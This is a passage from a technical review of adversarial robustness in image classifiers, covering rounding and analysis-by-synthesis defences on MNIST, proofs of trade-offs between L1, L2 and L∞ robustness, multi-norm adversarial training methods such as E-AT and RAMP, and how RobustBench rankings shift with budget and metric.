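Schott and colleagues' own rounded network did less well, though. It matched the challenge network's median of 0.34, but its accuracy at 0.3 was only 64%. They used a different network and many more attacks, either of which could explain the difference. Their summary that the challenge network performs "not much better than simple input binarization" is fair for the median but not for the accuracy at 0.3.

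Adversarial training does more than produce threshold filters. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image. Unlike rounding, a threshold filter still passes on small changes to bright pixels.

Rounding can even help an attacker in metrics other than L∞. The attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for rounding to turn it white, which is half the distortion otherwise needed. That probably explains why the rounded network had a lower L2 median than the ordinary one.

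The rounding defence and the challenge network both resist L∞ attacks less well on rotated digits. After a rotation of 20 degrees, the digits are still easy to read, and the error rate stays below 5%. If an attacker then applies an L∞ attack with a limit of 0.3, accuracy drops to 65% for both defences. Flipping five random pixels before the attack brings both below 50%. Neither the angle nor the pixels were chosen to suit the image, so searching for the most effective ones would presumably lower accuracy further. The MNIST challenge would have rejected all of these images, because rotating a digit turns some black pixels white.

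### Analysis by synthesis and the choice of limit

Schott and colleagues' alternative, ABS (analysis by synthesis), classifies an image by trying to reproduce it. It has a separate model for each of the ten digits. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images like its training examples from a short code, here eight numbers. To score an image x as digit c, ABS searches for the code z whose generated image comes closest:

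score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − K(z) ].

G(z) is the image that the model for digit c generates from code z, the distance is L2, σ is a constant and K(z) penalises unusual codes. The search tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The classifier chooses the digit with the highest score, apart from small corrections.

The score depends on L2 distance, so a small L2 change can't alter it abruptly. If we ignore the penalty, suppose the best image of the correct digit is at distance d from the input and the best image of any other digit is at distance D. A change of size ε can increase d and reduce D by at most ε each, so the label can't change until ε reaches (D − d)/2. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculate that, on average, no adversarial example lies within 0.69 of an ABS input. The calculation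 assumes that the search finds the best code, which they think it very nearly does. Their attacks needed a median change of 2.3, so the nearest adversarial examples could be much closer than the ones the attacks found.

Binary ABS is a version of ABS that also rounds pixels when it classifies an image. The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art robustness under L0, L2 and L∞, but only the two versions together support that claim. ABS leads under L2 but has almost no robustness at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Binary ABS has the highest medians under L∞ and L0, but under L2 it is no better than the challenge network. ABS measures distance in L2 and does best in L2, so it too shows some sign of being fitted to a metric.

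Whether Binary ABS beats the challenge network under L∞ depends on the limit. At 0.3, the challenge network is more accurate, with 88% against 77%. A limit of 0.35 would have reversed the ranking, because the challenge network's median distance is 0.34 and its accuracy would have been below 50%, while Binary ABS, with a median of 0.44, would have been above 50%. The challenge network loses 38 points between 0.30 and 0.34 because its designers trained it for exactly 0.3. Binary ABS declines more slowly because rounding protects a fully black or white pixel almost up to 0.5.

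Schott and colleagues call the challenge network's lead an artefact of the threshold. They are right about the ranking, since nothing about handwriting makes 0.3 a better limit than 0.35, but the lab's claim about changes of up to 0.3 still stands.

Schott and colleagues prefer the median because it doesn't require anyone to choose a limit. However, the median gives only one point on the robustness curve, where accuracy is 50%. The challenge network and the rounded network have the same L∞ median, yet their accuracies at 0.3 differ by 24 percentage points. Publishing the whole curve, as Schott and colleagues also did, shows such differences without requiring anyone to choose a limit.

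### Raising the limit to 0.6

A designer can also choose a new limit that suits a new defence. *ReabsNet* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2017) compared its defence with the challenge network at L∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.6. The defence has a "guardian" network that tries to detect altered images. If it flags an image, a second component modifies the image until the guardian accepts it, and a "master" network then assigns the label.

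At 0.3 the two defences were about level, with ReabsNet doing better against two of the six attacks, worse against three and the same against one. At 0.6 ReabsNet looked far stronger. It classified 97.3% of images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's targeted L2 attack, compared with 22.6% for the challenge network, and 99% under their untargeted L∞ attack, compared with 15%. The challenge network stayed ahead only against DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between labels. There it scored 94.6%, compared with 74.4% for ReabsNet.

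The comparison at 0.6 is unfair because that limit lets an attacker turn images uniformly grey, so no classifier can really be 99% accurate. ReabsNet's scores were also almost the same at both limits under four of the six attacks, which suggests that those attacks were weak. A likely reason is that the designers, as they acknowledge, didn't test an attacker who knew about the guardian. Their attacks on ReabsNet targeted only the master network, whereas the challenge network had no second component that an attacker could overlook.

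The scoring method added to the effect. If an attack needed a larger change than the limit allowed, the designers put the original image back, which the defence would nearly always get right. A limit of 0.3 therefore excluded many attacks that fooled the challenge network with somewhat larger changes, while a limit of 0.6 included them. Relaxing a limit can favour a defence, as a strict one can, especially when the defence's designers choose the new limit and run the attacks.

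### How ABS fared in later tests

The main doubt over ABS is that its search for codes prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage, so they designed an attack especially for it, called Latent Descent. The attack finds the most likely wrong digit, generates the best matching image of that digit and moves the input 1% of the way towards it, repeating until the label changes.

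This tailored attack was weaker than a general one. Against Binary ABS it needed a median L2 distance of 2.6, while DeepFool with estimated gradients needed only 1.4 and the Boundary Attack needed 6.0. Against the challenge network, DeepFool with estimated gradients needed 5.1 and the Boundary Attack only 1.4. The two models were almost equally robust under all attacks combined, but an evaluator who used only the Boundary Attack would have ranked Binary ABS far above the challenge network, and one who used only DeepFool with estimated gradients would have ranked it far below.

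Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) retested ABS and Binary ABS in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. With 25 pixels to change, the Pointwise Attack reduced ABS to 43% accuracy and Binary ABS to 63%, which agrees with the original medians of 22 and 36 pixels. The L0 result was therefore repeatable, but repeating the same attack can't reveal weaknesses it misses. For L∞, they copied Schott and colleagues' figures, including 60% for Binary ABS at a limit of 0.4. At that limit, their own PGD attack reduced a network trained like the challenge network to 7%.

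They also tested for the opposite error by altering digits until people saw a different digit, then checking whether each model changed its answer too. When the changes stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.4, an undefended network matched the new human label on 51% of these images, ABS on 18% and Binary ABS on 8%. With changes to about 25 pixels, the figures were 80%, 58% and 47%. Part of Binary ABS's high score at 0.4 may therefore come from keeping the same answer when one digit has been turned into another. This weakens the case for 0.4 as a fairer limit than 0.3 and counts against the hope that ABS would classify digits more as people do.

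Other researchers mostly reused the original measurements. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes ABS's results as good under L0 and L2 but its L∞ robustness as very low, and notes that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images. The method was also difficult to extend to harder data, and in Schott and colleagues' preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of images correctly.

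*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses Schott and colleagues' figures to estimate a union score, where the attacker can choose whichever of L∞, L2 and L1 is most damaging for each image. ABS scores at most 8% and Binary ABS at most 39%. These are upper bounds because each is the model's worst result in a single metric, and different images may fail under different metrics. The L2 figures also come from attacks limited to 1.5, while the other models in the comparison faced a limit of 2.0. A network adversarially trained only against L∞ attacks scored 3.7%.

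## Proofs of a trade-off, and their test on trained networks

The challenge network resisted L∞ attacks but not L2 or L0 attacks, while ABS did best in L2, the metric built into its score. Better training might produce a network that does well in every metric, or the metrics might conflict, so that a gain in one means a loss in another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the metrics conflict severely in a simple artificial task. When they trained networks on real images against several kinds of attack at once, the conflict was usually much milder.

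### What a guarantee in one metric implies in another

For any change v to an image with d pixel values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖v‖₂ ≤ d · ‖v‖∞.

As with the MNIST cube, a guarantee against L∞ changes of up to ε covers L2 and L1 changes only up to ε. A guarantee against L1 changes of up to ε covers L∞ changes only up to ε/d, because an L∞ attacker can change all d input values at once.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. Common budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. A guarantee at the L∞ budget covers every L2 change only up to about a sixteenth of the L2 budget, and every L1 change only up to less than 1/380 of the L1 budget. Within the L∞ budget, a change spread evenly over the image can reach an L1 size of 96, while a change to a single value can reach only 0.031. The ratio is d, so the gap widens as images get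 larger.

The inequalities give only the minimum robustness that a guarantee implies. A particular network might still resist both L∞ changes and much larger L1 changes, so proving a conflict requires a different argument.

### A task in which two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh used a two-class task that other researchers had devised to study the cost of robustness in ordinary accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

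- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1.

Because η is small, a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sum of all of them carries a lot. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features for inputs labelled +1 averages +200, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses only the sign of this sum is right 97.7% of the time.

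An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04. This moves the average sum from +200 to −200, its value for the other class. The strong feature, which is +1 or −1, hardly changes.

An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can't do the same, because shifting all the weak features by 0.04 would take a budget of 400. Using the whole budget on weak features lowers their sum only from 200 to 198. But the attacker can move the strong feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore resists the L1 attack but not the L∞ attack, and one that relies on the strong feature does the reverse.

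Theorem 1 rules out any cleverer combination of the features. With an L∞ budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error rate of at least one half across the two attacks. The proof compares two attacked inputs:

1. Take an input labelled +1 and apply the L∞ attack. The strong feature still looks like class +1, and the weak features now look like class −1.
2. Take an input labelled −1 and apply the L1 attack. The weak features still look like class −1, and the strong feature now looks like class +1.
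3. Both attacked inputs now follow the same distribution, so the classifier answers "+1" equally often on both. If it does so with probability p, it is right with probability p on the first and 1 − p on the second.
4. The same reasoning applies with the labels swapped. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 1, and stronger attacks within the budgets can only lower them.

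A classifier that ignores the input and always answers "+1" does just as well. In a two-class task like this one, Tramèr and Boneh call two types of change mutually exclusive perturbations if no classifier can get the average error below 50%. An attacker who can choose the more damaging type for each input does at least as much harm, so the union score can't exceed 50% either.

They proved a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, using a model in which the features form a grid and the strong feature varies around +1 or −1. The weak features are interchangeable, so a rotation matters only because it can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the noise of its neighbours. A classifier can ignore those positions and use the remaining weak features, but an L∞ attack then defeats it. The average error is at least one half minus a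 term proportional to 1/√N.

For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. With at least 200 weak features and η set to 2/√d, one classifier has an error rate below 10% against L∞ noise, and another does against shifts. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that no single classifier can bring its average error rate against the two attacks below about 42.5%.

### How much depends on the budgets

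Theorem 1 works because each attack has just enough budget to reverse one kind of evidence completely. The conflict can disappear with smaller budgets. If the L1 budget is below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that looks only at that sign has accuracy p₀ under both attacks. If the L1 budget stays at 2 but the L∞ budget falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the L∞ attack lowers the average sum only from 200 to 100, and a classifier that uses the sum is still right on about 84% of inputs under either attack. The theorem proves that two metrics can conflict, but it doesn't show whether they do at a given benchmark's budgets.

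The artificial task also differs from image recognition in how much information about the label survives an attack. An attacked input in the artificial task could equally well have come from either class, so no one can recover its label without knowing which attack produced it. A person can usually still read an MNIST digit after an L∞ change of 0.3 or a change to four pixels, so some information about the digit survives both attacks, and a better classifier could in principle use it.

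Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data are much simpler than real images and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suggest instead that current networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with the features in the paper's task. Testing this claim requires experiments on trained networks.

### Training against several attacks at once

Two adaptations of adversarial training compute one adversarial example for each type of attack on every training image. "Max" training uses only the example with the highest loss, while "average" training uses all of them.

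This required a fast L1 attack. The L1 version of PGD makes slow progress because each step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh's attack changes many of the pixels with the largest gradients at each step.

On MNIST the budgets were 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. On CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1. The spatial attacks rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. Tramèr and Boneh also trained specialist networks against one type of attack each. The table compares the union scores of the two training methods with the weakest specialist's score on its own attack, which is the highest union score one could expect without a trade-off.

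| Task | Weakest specialist | "Max" training | "Average" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| MNIST, L∞, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% |

In the first three tasks, training against both attacks lowered scores by 5 to 10 points, a much smaller drop than in the artificial task, where performance fell to chance. Training on L∞ alone was far worse, with union scores of 16.4%, 8.7% and 0.2% on the same three tasks.

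Different images failing under different attacks could explain only part of the shortfall, because the average accuracy also fell. On CIFAR-10 with L∞ and L1 attacks, "max" training averaged 64.1%, while the two specialists averaged 68.6% on their own attacks. The union score of 61.1% was close to the 64.1% average, so most images resisted both attacks or neither.

The CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against two attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the loss in accuracy appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the loss, whereas the limit in Theorem 1 holds for every classifier, regardless of the amount of data.

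The result for three metrics on MNIST needs a different explanation. No single gradient-based attack reduced the "max" network's accuracy below 70% in any metric, but the label-only Boundary Attack reduced its L2 accuracy to 59.7%, and all attacks together reduced the union score to 52.4%. Gradient masking had therefore made the network look considerably stronger than it was.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues had found in the challenge network. They found the same kind of filter in their own L∞-trained network and plotted the network's loss around sample images. The loss was flat except for abrupt steps, and gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples in directions that PGD had missed. These results support the threshold explanation more directly than the earlier attacks on the challenge network did.

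A network trained only on L2 attacks kept 71.8% accuracy under all the L2 attacks, so L2 training alone did not produce serious masking. When Tramèr and Boneh added L∞ attacks to the training, the network learned thresholds that resisted them. The thresholds also prevented the gradient-based attacks used in training from finding L1 and L2 adversarial examples, so training did little to make the network resist those. The 52.4% score therefore reflects a failure of the training method as well as any conflict between the metrics. Tramèr and Boneh propose training on gradient-free attacks as one remedy, though this would take a lot of computation.

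### Attacks that combine two changes

In a union score, the attacker picks one type of change for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who mixes two types, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of two p-norm attacks is no stronger than the better of the two alone. If one attack can lower the correct class's score by at most a and the other by at most b, the mixture can lower it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which never exceeds the larger of a and b. But they proved that a mixture of L∞ noise and rotation can beat either attack alone, even against a linear classifier.

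Against non-linear classifiers, mixing p-norm attacks can matter a great deal. Return to the example with 10,000 weak features, set p₀ to 97.7%, and give the attacker an L∞ budget of 0.03 and an L1 budget of 3. Consider the classifier

sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + 0.02 · (x₁ + … + x_d) ).

The classifier is right on at least 65% of inputs when the attacker must choose one type of change. The L1 attacker can lower the score by only 6 by reversing the strong feature, and has almost no effect on the weak ones. An attacker who mixes the two types can use two thirds of the L∞ budget to move the average of every weak feature to 0, and a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to 0. The input is then independent of the label, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time.

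Real networks behaved more like linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, mixing L∞ and L1 attacks lowered the "max" network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ noise with rotation lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, object that splitting the budget limits the attacker unreasonably, because people can't see L∞ noise on a rotated picture either. They let the attacker use the full budget for rotating and shifting the image, and then the full budget for L∞ noise. In a very similar two-class task, they prove that no linear classifier can do better than chance against this attack.

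Experiments by Rowe and colleagues show that a network with a good union score can still be weak against combined attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image had a union score of 49.86%, which is its accuracy when the attacker had to choose one attack. Its accuracy fell to 14.25% when the attacker applied both. Rowe and colleagues then trained a network on a random mixture of images altered by noise, rotation or both. This raised accuracy under the combined attack to 35.33% and left the union score almost unchanged at 49.17%. The first network's weakness therefore came largely from leaving the combination out of training.

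### What L1 and L∞ robustness give together

More encouragingly, Croce and Hein (2019) showed in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that a network which resists both L1 and L∞ changes can also have a useful guarantee in every p-norm between them, including L2.

The argument relies on the fact that many networks are piecewise linear. The space of possible images divides into regions, and within each one the network acts as a linear classifier with a flat boundary between any two labels. If the L1 set and the L∞ cube around an image both lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, then so does every point on a straight line between them. The guarantee therefore covers the convex hull, which is the two sets together with everything between them. The largest L2 distance that fits inside the hull is approximately

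√( ε₁ · ε∞ ),

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the L1 and L∞ budgets. This distance doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows. For an L1 budget of 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST, it is 0.316. Without the linear argument, the two guarantees together would cover L2 changes only up to about 0.105.

This is compatible with Theorem 1, because the theorem concerns whether a classifier that resists both L1 and L∞ changes can exist, while Croce and Hein assume one. To train such networks, they added a penalty that pushes the boundaries of the linear regions and the boundaries between labels away from the training images in both metrics.

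On MNIST they could then certify at least 79.2% of 1,000 test images against the union of L1 changes up to 1, L2 changes up to 0.3 and L∞ changes up to 0.1. The networks they trained with other methods had almost no certified accuracy against this union. On CIFAR-10 they certified 35.4%, with L1, L2 and L∞ limits of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, and the network classified only 53% of unaltered images correctly.

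These budgets are small. The L1 budget on MNIST is a tenth of Tramèr and Boneh's and lets an attack turn just one black pixel white. With budgets this small, there is little sign of a trade-off even without the special penalty. Under the union of the attacks, a network adversarially trained on L∞ alone misclassified 4.7% of the MNIST images, and one trained on all three metrics misclassified 4.9%. The true error rates may be higher, but the contrast with the 52.4% accuracy at larger budgets again suggests that the severity of the trade-off depends on the budgets.

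### Later methods and their scores

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, turned the geometric result into a faster training method called E-AT. For the common CIFAR-10 budgets, the hull covers L2 changes up to about 0.61 by their formula (they print 0.6178), above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. E-AT therefore leaves out L2 attacks and uses either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch of images, more often picking the one that currently causes more errors. It takes about as long as training for a single metric, while "max" training takes about three times as long.

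Three passes through the training data with E-AT raised a large network's union score from 8.1% to 51.2% and its L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3%. The network had started with one of the best L∞ scores, and its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On a leaderboard that scored only L∞, it would therefore have lost more than 11 points, even though the change made it much more robust overall.

Small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 allow a closer comparison of methods. Maini and colleagues introduced MSD in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Its training attack tries a step in each metric and keeps the one that raises the loss most. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) starts from "max" training on L1 and L∞ attacks. When the network correctly classifies the L∞ version of an image, RAMP also penalises the network for predicting differently on the L1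 version. It then adds part of the update from ordinary training to preserve accuracy on unaltered images.

The table uses the common budgets. Jiang and Singh reported the RAMP figures, and Croce and Hein reported the others.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
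| "Average" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP's union score is only 3.5 points below the L∞ specialist's score against L∞ attacks. RAMP's L1 accuracy is about 11 points below the L1 specialist's, but this larger gap barely affects the union score because L∞ attacks cause most of the failures at these budgets. RAMP also improves on the "max" training of 2019 by just 0.6 points, about as much as the scores vary between repeated runs.

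Larger networks and extra training data have helped more. With both, Jiang and Singh reached a union score of 53.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.6% for E-AT on the same network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, RAMP reached 29.1% and E-AT 23.4%, but RAMP's accuracy was 2.4 points lower than E-AT's both on unaltered images and under L∞ attacks.

The ranking of methods also depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT's union score on the small network was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for "max" training and 37.1% for RAMP. Robustness to L1 and L∞ attacks together would cover an L2 budget of only 0.61, so training without L2 attacks, as E-AT does, was no longer safe.

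Researchers have continued to report gains. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method and claims the best union scores so far at two sets of budgets on CIFAR-10. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them based on the input. It reports union scores of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84%. Jiang and Singh tested their method on different tasks, so these scores don't show whether it is stronger or weaker than *Robust CurveMoE*. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, so its figures can't be compared with the others.

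Many published models still resist mainly attacks limited by the metric that their designers trained for. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that worst-case accuracy across several metrics was on average 23.5 points below accuracy under L∞ alone.

Training on several p-norms also gives some protection against other kinds of changes. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks against six attacks they had not used in training, including artificial fog and snow, elastic distortion and changes to a few pixels. When the attacker chose the worst of the six for each image, a network trained only on L∞ attacks had 19.1% accuracy and one trained with RAMP had 26.1%.

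## Retests of published defences across metrics and budgets

The MNIST results come from small networks and simple greyscale digits. Designers have since built much larger defences for colour photographs, and most still train them against L∞ attacks. In retests of these models on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, L∞ training protected fairly well against L2 changes but very little against L1 changes, which partly matches the MNIST pattern. The evidence on ImageNet is more mixed, because a few L∞-trained models ranked near the top in every metric.

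### How RobustBench scores a defence

Researchers usually compare defences on RobustBench, which has leaderboards for L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions (changes such as noise, blur and fog that no attacker has chosen). Its L∞ limit is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The L∞ and L2 scores come from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the loss normally used in training.
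2. The same attack with a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong one.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack.

Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The second loss is useful because it isn't affected when all of a network's scores are multiplied by a large number. This scaling doesn't change any answer, but it can shrink the gradient of the ordinary loss to almost nothing. AutoAttack also needs no tuning, so a designer can't make a defence look strong by choosing a poor step size.

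Croce and colleagues accept a model only if its gradients are generally not zero, its output for a given image is always the same, and it doesn't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules would exclude two defences that were tested on MNIST. The network with rounded pixels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and ABS searches for the best code for every image. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. On RobustBench's website they make an exception for defences that come with proofs.

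AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which is a sign of masking. The warning is needed because AutoAttack can still overestimate the accuracy of such defences. It lowered one defence's accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

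### What the leaderboards cover

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on four of RobustBench's leaderboards. The three L∞ boards hold 98 models for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 30 for ImageNet, while the L2 board for CIFAR-10 holds 20. L∞ attacks therefore determine the rank of nearly nine in ten entries.

Croce and colleagues hoped to add leaderboards for sparse changes, for several p-norms at once and for attacks that designers had not trained against. Version 1.1.1 of their software still lists models only for L∞, L2 and common corruptions. The newest CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel counted date from 2024. The benchmark's code last changed in March 2025, according to an August 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

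The best L∞ score on CIFAR-10 in that version is 73.71%, compared with 66.56% in 2021. The best L2 score is 84.97%, and the best L∞ score on ImageNet is 59.68%. The software lists the MeanSparse model second on CIFAR-10, with 73.10%, but Bunzel gives its accuracy under AutoAttack as 75.28%, which would put it first. Neither source explains the difference. Someone may have found a stronger attack on this model, since RobustBench records the lowest accuracy under any known attack as well as the AutoAttack result.

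Some of RobustBench's figures show that a different budget would change the ranking. The model in fifth place on the CIFAR-10 L∞ board classifies 93.25% of unaltered images correctly and 70.69% of attacked ones. The model in sixth place scores 95.19% and 69.71%. The sixth-place model leads at a budget of zero and the fifth-place model leads at 8/255, so their robustness curves must cross in between.

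### Measuring whole curves

Scionis and colleagues retested 30 public models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under L0, L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 models had been trained against L∞ attacks, four against L2, two against L0, one against L1, and one against L1, L2 and L∞ together. All ten ImageNet models had been trained against L∞.

AutoAttack checks whether an image survives at one budget, so drawing a curve with it means running it again for every budget. Scionis and colleagues instead used attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run is enough to draw the whole curve. They adapted PGD to do this by shrinking its budget when a step fools the model and enlarging it when a step fails.

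They combined this attack with six existing ones and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Running every attack at full length would have taken too long, so they divided a limited number of queries among the attacks, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They started with no queries assigned and repeatedly gave more to whichever attack would improve the combined result most per extra query. They chose the division using 17 models and checked it on the other 13, where it worked almost as well.

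With 12,000 queries per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack in 62 of 90 comparisons at the standard budgets. It was strongest under L2, where it matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models. It did so on only 13 models under L∞, although the differences were small.

All seven attacks follow gradients, so the combination might have overrated any defence that masks them. Gradient-based attacks had already badly overrated the L2 robustness of the MNIST challenge network. For the CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack provides a partial check because it includes the black-box Square Attack. Its results were within two points of the combination's for every model at the standard L1, L2 and L∞ budgets. The study has no L0 version of AutoAttack, so the L0 results lack this check.

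### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each model's curve with what they call the defence frontier. For each image, the frontier takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the frontier's curve).

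The area under a curve equals the mean distance needed to fool the model, counting images it already gets wrong as 0. Suppose the pool has two models and the test has two images. The attacks fool model A at distances of 0.1 and 0.5, and model B at 0.3 on both images. The frontier distances are 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.4. Both models have a mean of 0.3 and therefore an index of 75%. Yet at a budget of 0.2, A has 50% accuracy and B has 100%, while at 0.4, A still has 50% and B has 0%.

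The index therefore doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. It also weights every budget equally up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, including budgets that may be large enough to change what a picture shows. Using the index instead of a single budget still leaves open which budgets should count.

The index is relative to the pool, so adding a very robust model would lower the existing models' percentages but not change their order, because they all share the same denominator. Percentages in different metrics are harder to compare. A model with 80% under L∞ and 60% under L2 isn't necessarily more robust to L∞ changes than to L2 changes in any absolute sense, because the two frontiers are different.

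### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places under L2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten models moved by at least two places under L∞ on ImageNet. Rankings therefore changed with the budget on these datasets as well as on MNIST, where the ranking reversed between L∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.35.

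Many of these moves may involve only small differences in accuracy. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models scored between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack, so a change of two points could move one of them past the other four. Each score also comes from only 1,000 images, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points.

At least one reversal was much larger than that. Wang and colleagues' network, trained against L∞, scored 71.1% under AutoAttack at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, while Maini and colleagues' network, trained against three metrics, scored 58.9%. At larger L2 budgets the order reversed, and over the whole curve Maini and colleagues' network scored slightly higher, with an index of 60.4% against 59.5%. A leaderboard that used only the standard budget would put Wang and colleagues' network 12.2 points ahead, even though the two are almost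 tied over the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models, tested on ImageNet, whose order reversed at L∞ budgets above the standard one. Most of the changes in the L∞ rankings must therefore come from smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more. A larger L∞ budget would apparently change RobustBench's rankings little.

### How rankings change with the metric

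Changing the metric had a larger effect. The table shows the accuracies of six of the CIFAR-10 models at the usual budgets of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, along with their ranks by the index, out of 20.

| Model | Trained against | L∞ accuracy | L2 accuracy | L1 accuracy | Rank in L∞ / L2 / L1 / L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, first network | L∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 1 / 16 / 14 / 13 |
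| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% | 9 / 13 / 16 / 19 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ResNet-18 | L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% | 12 / 1 / 2 / 5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 16 / 3 / 1 / 3 |
| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% | 15 / 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Zhong and colleagues, second network | L0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 18 / 18 / 18 / 1 |

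The model with the best L∞ index ranked in the bottom half on every other metric. Two other L∞-trained models slightly outscored it at the standard budget of 8/255, with about 68% each, so which model leads under L∞ depends on whether one uses the index or that budget. Zhong and colleagues' L0-trained network led under L0 but had almost no robustness to the standard L∞ and L1 attacks.

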